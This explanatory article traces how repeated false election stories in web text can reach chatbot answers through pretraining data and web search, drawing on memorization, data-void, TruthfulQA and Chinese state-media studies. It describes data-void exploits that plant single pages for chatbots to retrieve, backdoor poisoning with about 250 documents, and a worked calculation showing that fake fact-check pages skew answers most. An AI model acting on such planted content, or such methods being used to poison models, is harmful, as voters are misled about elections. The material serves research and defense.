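# How recurring false narratives in web text surface in chatbot answers about elections

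## How a claim on the web reaches a chatbot's answer

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers train the model on a huge collection of documents, largely web pages, and many chatbots also search the web before they answer. Voters ask these systems whether a count was honest, who is standing, and where to vote. False stories about elections, some of them repeated on a great many web pages, can get into the answers through training or search. Researchers disagree about whether a chatbot becomes more likely to pass on a false story when more web pages repeat it.

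To illustrate the steps, suppose that the fictional Marlow County counts its mail ballots overnight, and by morning a website claims that election workers burned two thousand of them to hand the race to the governor. Other sites repeat the claim. Real cases have been similar. In October 2024, a video appeared to show someone ripping up ballots in Pennsylvania. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence and two other agencies judged in a joint statement that Russian actors had manufactured the video (ODNI, 2024).

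The Marlow story is a false narrative, which is a false story about who did what and why. People retell such a story in many wordings, and it contains several claims, each a single statement that someone can check as true or false. The claims here are that ballots burned, there were two thousand of them, election workers lit the fire, and they did it for the governor. Kate Starbird, who co-founded the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, told Public News Service (2024) that many election rumors start with something real, such as a voting machine that failed to record a vote correctly, which people then twist into a larger story. If a small accidental fire in a Marlow storeroom had burned some ballots, the first claim would be true but the narrative would still be false.

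### The training route

A crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, copies the Marlow pages into an archive. Common Crawl, a free public archive that developers use to build many training collections, saved 2.16 billion pages in its October 2026 crawl. Suppose forty of those pages carry the story.

Many developers do not publish what they do with such pages, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the whole process for one family of models. The developers started with 252.6 billion crawled documents. Automatic rules removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or internal repetition, and everything not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents. None of these rules tests whether a page is true, so a tidy English article making false claims about burned ballots would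 pass them all.

Next the team removed duplicates. Exact copies made up 67% of the pool. A search for near-copies, such as the same article on several sites with different headers and footers, removed 23% of what remained. Finally, the team cut long passages that recurred across documents, leaving 9.7 billion documents.

Removing duplicates affects how often a repeated story appears in the training data. If thirty of the forty Marlow pages are the same article word for word, only one copy remains. Some near-copies can also remain, because the team looked for them within each of 32 batches and not across batches. The other ten pages tell the story in their own words, so they all stay. Someone counting web pages would find forty whether they were copies of one text or separate retellings, but the training data would contain roughly one document in the first case and forty in the second. Different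 wording does not prove separate origin, since one propagandist with a rewriting tool can produce ten different texts, just as ten journalists can.

Ettinger and colleagues then sorted the remaining pages by topic and gave each a quality score. The scoring program had learned from examples of explanatory answers and chatbot conversations, so it measures how closely a page resembles that kind of writing. The team removed low-scoring pages and could repeat the best ones up to seven times. A story can therefore appear more often or less often in the training data than it does on the web. Web pages made up 76% of the final mix.

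Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it better predicts each next piece of text in the collection. If the Marlow story leaves a trace, it is a change in the probabilities the model assigns to words that could follow "Marlow County ballots", not an entry in a stored list of facts. Researchers call the pretrained model a base model, and it continues a sentence much as web text would.

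Post-training turns the base model into an assistant with a set manner and rules. Olmo 3 was trained first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then on tasks that rewarded good output. Developers can also use post-training to counter falsehoods. Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues (2026), in *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models*, recommend using deliberately misleading prompts and rewarding the model when it identifies the false information and declines to generate more. A model can therefore have learned a false story but seldom repeat it in answers, which is one reason findings about base models do not apply directly to chatbots.

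Claims also reach a chatbot slowly through training. The web pages in Olmo 3's training data end at 31 December 2024, so they cannot include a rumor from a 2026 election.

### The search route

A chatbot may search the web, so a voter who asks "Did Marlow County burn ballots?" the morning after the count can still get the story. In this process, called retrieval, the model writes one or more search queries, a search engine returns pages, and the software adds text from some of them to the model's input along with the question. Retrieval does not change the model's weights, and the same question may return different pages a day later.

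A false claim can reach a chatbot's answer through web search even if it appears on only one page. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, made up 56 harmless falsehoods on subjects with little or no web coverage, published a single page about each, and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The planted material appeared in 31% of the answers. Every question used the planted page's terms or framing, as someone who had already heard the rumor would, so the figure is weak evidence of how chatbots would answer a broad question such as whether voting by mail is safe.

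### Data voids

The experiment worked because its subjects were data voids. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft's Bing coined the term, which *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) defines as a search term for which the available relevant data "is limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". The report's example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. Hardly anyone searched for it, and the results were mostly automatically generated pages of weather and property data, so a new page could have reached the top results with modest effort. Marlow County would be in the same position until the night of the fire.

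The design of search engines made this worse. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), boyd recalled that they tried to return something even when there was too little information on a subject, without ever reporting the shortage.

In 2019 Golebiewski and boyd, in a second edition of *Data Voids*, distinguished five types:

- Breaking news: searches for a name jump before reporters have published much. In February 2020 a faulty app delayed the results of the Iowa Democratic caucuses, and people searched for "Iowa Caucuses Rigged". This void closed fast. EC, Copeland and colleagues (2020), in *Filling the Data Void*, found mainstream outlets addressing the rumor during the jump in searches and even slightly before it.
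- Strategic new terms: manipulators coin a phrase, publish pages around it and then push it into wide use. "Sharpiegate" is the nearest election case, though it may have been a hashtag that caught on rather than a planned coinage. It named the false story that Arizona polling places in 2020 gave Trump supporters felt-tip pens so that their ballots would fail. The Arizona broadcaster AZPM reported that two fact-checking sites had already debunked it.
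- Outdated terms: writers abandon a term while people still search for it, and someone else supplies the fresh pages. The usual example is "social justice"; elections offer no obvious one.
- Fragmented concepts: two phrasings of one subject lead to separate sets of pages. A search for "Marlow County ballot audit" might find the county's own account, and "Marlow County ballot burning" only the rumor.
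- Problematic queries: reliable sites do not address a loaded phrase in its own terms, so the pages that do are bad ones. *Disinformation optimised*, a study of junk news sites on Google, gives the search "Obama illegal alien", and found that the sites were most profitable around events such as the 2016 and 2018 US elections.

In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) ran 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media. Their model classed between 0.44% and 1.16% of the result pages as low-quality data voids, though the queries were not a random sample of what people search for. Google had put its low-quality warning on far fewer pages. The warning stopped appearing in August 2024, three months before the US presidential election, although the quality of the results stayed about the same.

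Voids can also be short-lived. Local officials and police debunked the Pennsylvania video within three hours, according to WHYY's *Russian actors made fake video depicting mail-in ballots for Trump being destroyed*. A chatbot that searched in the first hour would have had different material from one that searched that evening.

### Four ways to be wrong about Marlow County

A chatbot can be wrong about an election in different ways. For example, it might repeat a false narrative by saying that workers burned ballots to help the governor. If it gets the number of damaged ballots wrong but doesn't mention a plot, it makes a single false claim. If it gives a registration deadline that was correct until the state changed it last year, it states an outdated fact. If it tells a voter to go to a school that no web page has ever listed as a polling place, the model made the error up.

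These three errors have different causes. Repetition could plausibly explain the claim about burned ballots. It might also help explain the old deadline, since pages that were correct when written can outnumber the page with the new date. A propaganda filter wouldn't remove those pages, because nobody lied in them. The imaginary polling place has no source on the web, so repetition can't explain it. An audit that reports only the percentage of wrong answers combines all these errors, so it can't show whether widely repeated falsehoods appear in answers more often than obscure ones.

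### How researchers score the answers

In an audit, researchers ask chatbots a fixed set of questions and score the answers. *LLMs as information warriors* (2024) has a typical design. Three of its authors chose false stories that the Kremlin had often used about the war in Ukraine, and the team wrote 28 prompts, each with a baseline answer for comparison. They typed the prompts by hand into three chatbots in October 2023 and again in May 2024, always from one university network to limit any effect of location. Google replaced the model behind its chatbot between the two rounds, so a change in that chatbot's score could come from the new model as easily as from a change in the web.

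To test chatbots, analysts at the company NewsGuard draw on a database of hundreds of false claims and pose as, for instance, a voter or a worried parent. Sadeghi (2025) reports in *AI and Data Voids* that in July 2024 ten chatbots repeated stories from one Russian influence operation 31.75% of the time. This figure does not measure how often ordinary answers are false, because NewsGuard tested stories it already knew to be false.

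Such a score depends heavily on how the questions are worded. "What happened to the mail ballots in Marlow County?" is neutral, while "Why did Marlow County burn ballots?" is a leading question that assumes a false claim, so the chatbot has to contradict the user to answer correctly. Guerra and colleagues found no large difference between neutral, excited and skeptical prompts, but that result concerns only tone. Some of their neutral prompts already assumed the planted claim, such as one asking why governments were using 5G towers to push people into rural areas, so the comparison does not show that leading questions are harmless.

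When a chatbot's web search is off, a false answer has to come from the model itself. When search is on, it may come from the model or from the pages retrieved, and a link to a page is only a partial clue to which. In *LLMs grooming or data voids*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) audited chatbots on Kremlin stories and let each chatbot search or not as it normally would. They explain in *Additional methodological details* that they did this because people typically use chatbots without adjusting the settings. This is the right choice for estimating what users see, but it makes it harder to find out why they see it.

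The measured rate also depends on what counts as repeating a claim. Guerra and colleagues sorted each answer by whether it used the planted content, cited it with a link, listed only the link, or left it out. Their 31% figure includes the first three outcomes, but 26.8% of the used or cited content came with a warning. Excluding those cases and the bare links lowers the figure to about 22%. A loose enough rule would even count an answer that says the Marlow fire never happened.

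### Putting the question to a test

Sadeghi argues that once dozens of outlets have injected a falsehood into the web, its repetition by AI "becomes almost inevitable". *LLMs grooming or data voids* offers the rival explanation that chatbots cite Kremlin-linked sites where credible information is missing. It is hard to tell from bad answers alone which explanation applies, because a propaganda campaign such as the Pravda network can flood a subject that nobody else covers.

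Sadeghi's own evidence includes a case that distinguishes between them. NewsGuard asked chatbots about the massacre at Bucha in Ukraine, which the Kremlin denied and news organizations covered in many languages. All but one identified it as a Russian atrocity and rejected the denials. One case settles little, but it suggests the comparison that would settle the question.

Researchers could test whether chatbots repeat false election stories because the stories are widely repeated on the web or because reliable information is scarce. For each story in a set, they would count the separate retellings on the web and the reliable pages on the same subject, then measure how often chatbots state the story as fact when asked the same kind of question. They would need both counts because famous falsehoods attract fact-checks, so the two tend to rise together. If repetition drives the answers, chatbots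 should most often repeat the stories with the most retellings, even among stories with equally good reliable coverage. If missing information drives them, chatbots should do worst where reliable pages are fewest, even if the story is rarely told.

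## What repetition in training text does to a model's memory

Counting the retellings of a false story is useful only if a model's output depends on how often something occurred in its training text. This dependence is called a frequency effect. Researchers have measured frequency effects mostly in base models, and mostly with texts and facts unrelated to elections. Even so, their results narrow the plausible effects of repeating a story like the one about Marlow County.

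### Copies of the same text

Repetition most plainly affects memorization, a model's ability to reproduce training text word for word or nearly so. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured memorization in GPT-Neo, a family of four models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. Parameters are essentially a model's weights, and model size is usually measured by their number. The models were trained on the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte text collection, so the team could count exactly how often each passage appeared in it.

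They grouped passages by number of copies, from 2 to about 900, and sampled 1,000 passages from each group at each of ten lengths. They then gave a model the opening of a passage and had it continue with the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) at each step. They counted a passage as memorized only if the next 50 tokens, about 25 words, matched the original exactly.

The models rarely reproduced passages that had only a few copies, and the rate rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of copies. Going from 3 copies to 30 would therefore add about as many percentage points as going from 30 to 300, so each further copy adds less than the one before. A model ten times larger memorized 19 percentage points more of the sample. To check that the larger models weren't just better at predicting text in general, the team gave the same openings to GPT-2, which was trained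 on a different collection. It completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

The biggest model reproduced 33% of the passages when prompted with 50 tokens of the original and 65% when prompted with 450. A model can therefore hold text that an ordinary question would never bring out. For example, a voter asking about ballots in Marlow County wouldn't include half of the article in the question.

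The relationship was less consistent in other models. T5, which learns by filling in missing words, reproduced passages with 138 to 158 copies more often than passages with 159 to 196, apparently because many in the first group were mostly blank space. The OPT models were trained on a de-duplicated collection that overlapped with the Pile. Even the 66-billion-parameter version reproduced less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo did, and Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether the de-duplication or the different mix of documents was the cause.

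Counting existing copies can be misleading, because text that people copy often, such as a software license, may be easier to learn for other reasons. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by choosing passages at random and inserting each one up to 256 times into the training data of new models. Memorization again rose with the number of copies, and models with 8 billion parameters needed fewer copies to memorize a passage than models with 1 billion.

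Some of the models trained on many different versions of made-up biographies instead of exact copies, and these models could still supply a person's details in response to prompts they had not seen. At high counts, the larger model did better with rewordings than with copies when the prompt contained only the person's name. This suggests that ten rewritten articles about Marlow County could leave a model with more usable knowledge than ten identical ones, even before de-duplication removes the identical ones. However, models trained on reworded exam questions failed to answer the original questions.

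### Documents about the same fact

A chatbot can repeat a story without reciting an article. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) is more relevant here. It compared models' answers to factual questions with the number of relevant documents in their training data. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", a document was relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. The team counted relevant documents for thousands of questions, across 2.1 terabytes of text, and tested the models without any search.

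BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of the questions correctly when there were ten relevant documents in its training text and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't inherently harder, although people had the necessary Wikipedia text in front of them. In a more direct test, the team picked questions from every range of document counts, deleted all the relevant documents, and trained a new 4.8-billion-parameter model on what was left. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that had once had many relevant documents but hardly changed on those with few, where the original model had already done poorly. The deletions removed about 30% of the collection, but the reduced training made the new model only slightly worse in general, so losing the relevant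 documents must have caused most of the drop.

The implications for a false story are less clear, because a document counted as relevant if it mentioned both names, whatever it said about them. When the team checked 300 documents by hand, a third contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something useful. For Dante's birthplace, this loose criterion only adds noise to the count. For Marlow County, it would include both a page saying that workers burned ballots and a page saying that they didn't. The experiment can't show whether the second page offsets the first or strengthens the link between the county and the fire.

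Larger models still struggle with rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. They thought retrieval was more promising because adding three Wikipedia paragraphs to the prompt helped most on those questions. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) reviewed the later research in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* and reported that scaling had improved average performance but failures on rare knowledge persisted. A rumor that appears on only forty pages is also rare knowledge, so a model may well finish training with no usable memory of either the rumor or the correction.

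### How a fact enters and fades

The curves above describe finished models. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) studied what happens during training in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They resumed pretraining on partly trained versions of OLMo, a forerunner of Olmo 3, with 120 invented passages mixed into the data. One passage described the fortieth government of Mars, led by Zorgon. In the main comparison, each passage appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either in identical wording or reworded each time. A step is one adjustment of the model's weights, made after processing a batch of documents.

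The probability that the model gave to the correct ending of test sentences jumped right after each exposure to the passage. The jump was largest for sentences copied from the passage, smaller for reworded ones, and smallest for sentences that required combining several facts. The probability then fell until the next exposure, but each new gain came before the previous one had disappeared, so the gains added up.

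To describe the fading, let R(t) be the fraction of the gain that remains t steps after its peak. Chang and colleagues found that R falls in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of t:

R(t₁) − R(t₂) ≈ a × log(t₂ / t₁)

The model loses about as much between step 10 and step 100 as between step 100 and step 1,000. A larger value of a means faster forgetting. In the middle of pretraining, on test sentences taken directly from the passage, a was 0.25 for facts learned from exact copies and 0.21 for facts learned from rewordings. Exact copies produced larger initial gains, but these faded faster in most comparisons, and by 2,000 steps the model remembered the facts about equally well with either method.

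This suggests a threshold for the gap between repetitions of a fact. If the fact reappears before the model has lost the gain from the last exposure, the gains accumulate and the model can eventually state the fact. If the gap is too long, the model returns to where it started each time, however long training lasts. Chang and colleagues hypothesize that this is why models do badly on rare facts. They don't give a fixed threshold, and it probably varies from one fact to another.

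In *Hubble*, Wei and colleagues found that the finished model had not memorized passages they inserted only in the first quarter of training. Inserting the passages only in the last quarter led to more memorization than spreading them throughout. Developers usually shuffle the order of training data, so this doesn't mean that the newest web pages have the most influence.

### Does the count matter, or the share?

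Suppose a developer makes a training collection five times as large without adding any pages about Marlow County. The collection still has forty pages with the story, but their share of it falls to a fifth of what it was.

If Chang and colleagues are right, a story should be harder to learn when training gets longer but the number of copies stays the same. A story that occurs n times in T steps of training appears every T/n steps on average. Multiplying T by five makes the gaps five times longer, so what the model gains from each copy has more time to fade before the next. Wei and colleagues tested nearly this case in *Hubble* by putting the same passages, with the same numbers of copies, into collections of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model memorized them less well in the larger collection on nearly every measure, and the team concluded that memorization depends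 on how frequent a passage is relative to the size of the collection.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) seems to show the opposite. In its experiments, about 250 planted documents were enough to change how a model behaved after a particular trigger phrase. The number was nearly the same for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. For the largest model, the planted documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

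One possible explanation is that larger models learn more from each exposure, which would cancel the dilution. Chang and colleagues found bigger jumps in a 7-billion-parameter model than in a 1-billion-parameter one. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Souly and colleagues also varied the amount of ordinary text for models of a fixed size, and the planted documents still worked about equally well.

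It matters more that the experiment tested planted triggers, not beliefs. The trigger phrase appeared only in the planted documents, which all showed the model the same simple response to it. An election story is a set of claims about places and people that other pages also discuss, sometimes to deny the claims. The lack of conflicting text can't explain the whole difference from *Hubble*, since no other text conflicted with the made-up biographies either, and dilution still weakened the model's memory of them. Perhaps a single response is easier to retain than a set of details. Either way, 250 is not an estimate of how many articles it takes to make a model assert that Marlow County burned ballots.

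For a disputed story, the false version's share of the text on the same subject may also matter. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems with both correct and incorrect worked solutions. In one condition, the incorrect solutions all followed the same false rule. When correct and incorrect solutions were equally common, models of 418 million to 3 billion parameters gave the correct solution about 50% of the probability, so they had no preference for the truth. When 60% of the solutions were false, models preferred the false one in 72% of comparisons, and this rose to 90% when 80% were false.

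When the errors were random, by contrast, the correct solution kept a modest advantage even when correct and incorrect solutions were equally common. In a model with 86 million parameters, for example, it received 59% of the probability. If this carries over to ordinary text, a false story that everyone tells the same way would be more dangerous than a rumor with many contradictory versions. Whether it does is very uncertain, because Krestnikov's evidence is mostly about arithmetic and algebra, and the paper makes no claims about commercial models.

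Krestnikov's models also started with no knowledge. A model that gets an update with recent web pages already has a great deal. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the training of existing Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on text about 52 well-known facts such as the capital of France. They varied the proportion of the text that was false:

| False share of the added text | How often the false answer won |
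|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55% |

When half of the added text was false, fewer than half of the models' answers were false, presumably because the models had seen the correct facts so many times before. That earlier exposure would not protect against a newly invented rumor. However, the added text contained only statements about these facts, so the exposure was far more concentrated than in a normal update. The models' answers also tended to change little for long stretches and then switch abruptly, so it is risky to estimate values between the rows of the table.

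A model's size affects how small a share of its training text can influence it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted comments favoring one company over a rival. When these comments made up 0.001% of the training tokens, they shifted the preference of a 1.3-billion-parameter base model by 11 percentage points and that of a 65-million-parameter model by 3. Post-training removed most of the effect in the larger model.

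These experiments measure different things, but their results are reasonably consistent. The share of the training text that discusses a story affects whether the model learns anything about it. If the model does learn about it, the balance between assertions and denials seems to predict which version it repeats better than that share does. The evidence for this second finding is weaker because it comes from mathematics and trivia.

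### A worked illustration: 900 assertions and 100 refutations

Even that balance varies with the prompt, because a base model continues the kind of text it has been given. The figures in the following example are invented.

Suppose 1,000 documents in a training collection discuss the Marlow County ballots. In 900, the writer claims that workers burned ballots to help the governor, and in the other 100 the writer refutes that claim. The documents come from partisan forums and from pages written in the style of a fact-check, a few of which are propaganda.

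| Kind of page | Assert | Refute | Share that assert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan forum | 870 | 10 | 99% |
| Fact-check style | 30 | 90 | 25% |
| All | 900 | 100 | 90% |

If the model has learned these proportions exactly, it presents the story as true with 90% probability when the prompt mentions the ballots but gives no hint about the kind of page. The probability rises to 99% if the prompt reads like a forum post and falls to 25% if it has the heading and layout of a fact-check, even though the training data is the same.

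Most prompts are less clear-cut. Say the prompt includes the phrase "according to county officials", which appears on 60% of the fact-check-style pages and 5% of the forum pages. That makes 72 pages of the first kind and 44 of the second. If the phrase is equally common among assertions and refutations within each kind, the probability of an assertion is

(72 × 0.25 + 44 × 0.99) / 116 ≈ 0.53

A phrase that merely sounds official has brought the answer from 90% down to about even.

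If supporters of the story double the number of forum pages, with the same mix of opinions, the figure for the neutral prompt rises only from 90% to 94%, and the figure for the fact-check prompt stays at 25%. Publishing 180 fake fact-checks instead would be a smaller campaign, but it would do more damage to the answers a careful reader is likely to trust, because the share of fact-check-style pages that assert the story would rise from 30 in 120 (25%) to 210 in 300 (70%).

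The answer also depends on how the software selects words. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to asserting a claim and 10% to refuting it. Software that always selects the most likely continuation will assert the claim every time, while software that samples at random according to those probabilities will refute it in about one answer in ten.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) examined news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event was certainly true or certainly false. Two events marked false occurred in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. A model can therefore predict text better by keeping track of what sort of document it is in, which is some evidence for the assumption that models can use context this way. Such labels generally record whether the article presents an event as having happened, so the result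 is better evidence that denials cluster within articles than that lies do.

The illustration also suggests why leading questions are risky. "Why did Marlow County burn ballots?" resembles text from a page whose writer assumes the fire happened. Post-training can reduce this risk by teaching a chatbot to answer every question as a careful explainer would, which makes its answers more like the second row of the table.

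### Popular falsehoods and TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) was the first well-known test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods. Its 817 questions cover areas such as health, law and politics, and were written so that some people would get them wrong because of a common misconception. When asked who really caused 9/11, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that the US government did. Lin and colleagues called such answers imitative falsehoods, meaning false statements to which a model gives high probability because they are likely in its training text.

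The best model, a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged accuracy, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. The 58% overstates how well the model did, because "No comment" counted as truthful. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative.

Surprisingly, larger models were generally less truthful. The largest GPT-Neo model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave a true but uninformative answer about glass, while the largest model's answer was that you would have seven years of bad luck. Larger models did better on similarly worded questions that involved no misconception, so the wording alone didn't explain the decline.

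Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models do worse because they imitate their training text more closely, including its errors. This is plausible, but the test doesn't show that models repeat a misconception more often when it is more common in the training data, because nobody counted how often the misconceptions appeared there. When choosing 437 of the 817 questions, the team also discarded candidates that the largest GPT-3 model consistently answered correctly, which put that model at a disadvantage. This can't explain the decline in the other model families, which weren't used to select questions.

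The finding no longer holds as a general rule. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) compared models of different sizes in 14 families. Among the smaller models, better reasoning scores went with worse TruthfulQA scores. Above a certain size, which varied by family, the two improved together. Phi and Gemma, two families with more carefully selected training data, showed no decline at any size tested. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* likewise describes the finding as something that large models like GPT-3 showed when the test first came out.

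Some of the later improvement may be due to flaws in the test. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) reported that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. In response, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) released a version with two answers per question, chosen to be similar in form, in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. They judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model they tested, was probably close to human performance on it. But *judging by the cover* found that six surface features, such as an answer's length and the number of negations in it, still help separate true answers from false ones.

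Progress can also be uneven within a single training run. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave models examples of obviously true claims and obviously false ones, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan. It then tested them on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that Mercury's day is longer than its year. As pretraining went on, the models alternated between favoring what was true and favoring what merely sounded true.

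Good scores on TruthfulQA are weak evidence that a model will answer accurately about election rumors. The benchmark includes old misconceptions, such as those about cracked knuckles and broken mirrors. People have published corrections to these for years, so a model has probably trained on both the misconception and the correction many times. A new or local rumor may be retold hundreds of times before anyone publishes a correction.

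## Chinese state-scripted news: from web archive to chatbot answer

Most experiments on repetition use invented people, trivia or arithmetic. Real political text has publishers who want readers to believe it, and China is an unusually large example because its government gives newspapers scripts to print. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces this scripted news from a web archive to chatbots' answers in six studies.

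The studies measure whether answers favor the Chinese government, not whether the answers are true, and few of the questions concern elections. They are still relevant to false election stories because they cover the whole path from web pages that repeat a message, through model training, to the answers of commercial chatbots.

Waight and colleagues started with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. The first contained 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that an earlier project had classified as following scripts from the Communist Party's Publicity Department or another central body. The second contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought and distributes approved news.

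### Where the copies turned up

The first study looked for this text in CulturaX, a public, de-duplicated training dataset built from Common Crawl. Its Chinese part has 189 million documents. The team compared documents by their five-word sequences and counted a pair as a match if its cosine similarity was at least 0.2. This score runs from 0 for two documents with no sequence in common to 1 for two with all the same sequences. Two documents that each contain 500 different sequences, once each, would score 0.2 if they shared 100 of them.

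Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs by hand. Among pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant judged that 86% involved copying, either from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the name. Documents about soccer or the weather matched at about the overall rate. Scripted news therefore makes up a much larger share of the training text about Chinese leaders than of the Chinese training text as a whole.

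Waight and colleagues compare the 1.64% with the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own site, which is about 41 times smaller. However, this compares passages copied anywhere on the web with pages from a single site. In a fairer comparison, where the team also searched for copied Wikipedia text, state-coordinated text was about 12 times as common.

Only 12.2% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, compared with 7.64% of all the Chinese documents. The team's list of such sites was probably incomplete, but the ten sites with the most matches included a biotech company's, a machine manufacturer's and one for reading fiction. Most matches were not reprints, and many were pages that combined unrelated items, only some of which overlapped with a script. The researchers think more of the matches probably came from official wording spreading across the Chinese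 internet than from newspapers that had to carry the scripts.

This makes it hard to keep a repeated story out of training data. Filtering by a list of propaganda sites would miss most of the copies, and searching for duplicate articles would miss a paragraph copied into an otherwise different page. The matching method can also overcount retellings, because a document can match by sharing stock official phrases without telling the same story.

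### What commercial models had memorized

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the second study looked for signs of memorization. The team used a statistical method to pick the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most characteristic of state-coordinated media and another 1,000 characteristic of other Chinese web text. They gave five models the first ten words of each phrase and compared each model's continuation with the real ending. They counted a phrase as memorized if changing fewer than 40% of the characters would turn the continuation into the real ending.

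By this measure, the models had memorized between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, which was at least as high as their rates for the ordinary phrases. A stricter limit of 20% roughly halved the rates.

The models more likely memorized the state-coordinated phrases than guessed their endings from the set formulas common in official Chinese. To check this, the team looked up how each opening continued in a sample of about 9.5 million web documents. Only 6% of the state-coordinated openings had a single ending there, compared with 44% of the ordinary ones, so the state-coordinated phrases were harder to guess.

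The team also tested three-sentence passages from 6,499 scripted articles, each of which at least thirty newspapers had printed on the same day. Claude 3 Opus completed 26 of the passages nearly word for word, and the other four models together completed 24. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the companies' training data included whole scripted articles. Scripted text that a model memorizes can be true. For example, three of the models could complete a passage reporting the Chinese central bank's interest-rate cut of May 2015.

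*Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, reports that newer and larger models complete more of the phrases. A model that can finish a slogan may not agree with it when a user asks for an opinion, so the next study tested the effect on answers.

### Adding scripted news to a model's training

The third study used Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters and very little Chinese in its original training data. The team continued its pretraining in three separate runs, each with a different kind of Chinese text:

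- scripted news articles
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- ordinary web pages of similar length from CulturaX, excluding any that resembled state-coordinated media.

They saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000, and gave each copy the same short post-training, mostly in English, so that it could answer questions. They then asked each copy 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favorable to China than the answer from the original Llama model, which had received only the post-training. If there were no difference, the copy's answers would be judged more favorable 50% of the time.

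After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favorable answer almost 80% of the time, up from 50%. Training on other news or ordinary web pages also made its answers more favorable, but by less. The model barely knew Chinese, so any Chinese text might have had some effect, as might any news about the same subjects. Only the additional increase in the scripted-news run can be due to the scripts.

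The comparison probably understates the effect of state control as a whole, because the government also controls the newspapers that supplied the unscripted articles. On the other hand, the articles were matched on topics as broad as "business and finance", so a scripted article and its match could be about quite different events.

The scripted training set included the 6,499 widely printed articles, which fell into only 1,788 clusters, so the same script probably appeared several times. The unscripted articles presumably repeated each other less. The stronger effect of scripted news could therefore come from its message, its repetition, or both. Training one model on a single version of each script and another on all the versions would help separate these explanations.

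One of the questions was whether Chinese local elections are fair and just. Here is how four versions of the model answered, in summary:

| Extra training | Answer about local elections |
|---|---|
| None | Fair to a certain extent, with rules and monitoring |
| Scripted news | Fair, with a government that ensures openness and punishes misconduct |
| Other state-controlled news | Fair, but with problems, such as candidates needing government approval |
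| Ordinary web pages | Fair, with free voting in a multi-party system |

The model trained on scripts gave the government the most credit, but the model trained on ordinary web pages made the clearest factual error. The error was about China's minor parties, which accept the Communist Party's leadership and don't compete with it for power. One set of answers is weak evidence, but it shows how a score for favorable tone can miss a false claim.

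The main result held when the team repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. The effect was strongest for questions in Chinese. It also appeared in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share some written characters, and therefore some tokens, with Chinese. The effect was smaller for questions in English. Translating the post-training examples into Chinese weakened the effect on Chinese answers. Commercial developers do far more post-training than this, so they may weaken it further.

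The size of the effect in Llama is also a poor basis for estimating its size in ChatGPT, because the researchers trained Llama on the added text last, without mixing in other material. The researchers advise caution in their Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, because recently added documents tend to influence a model more.

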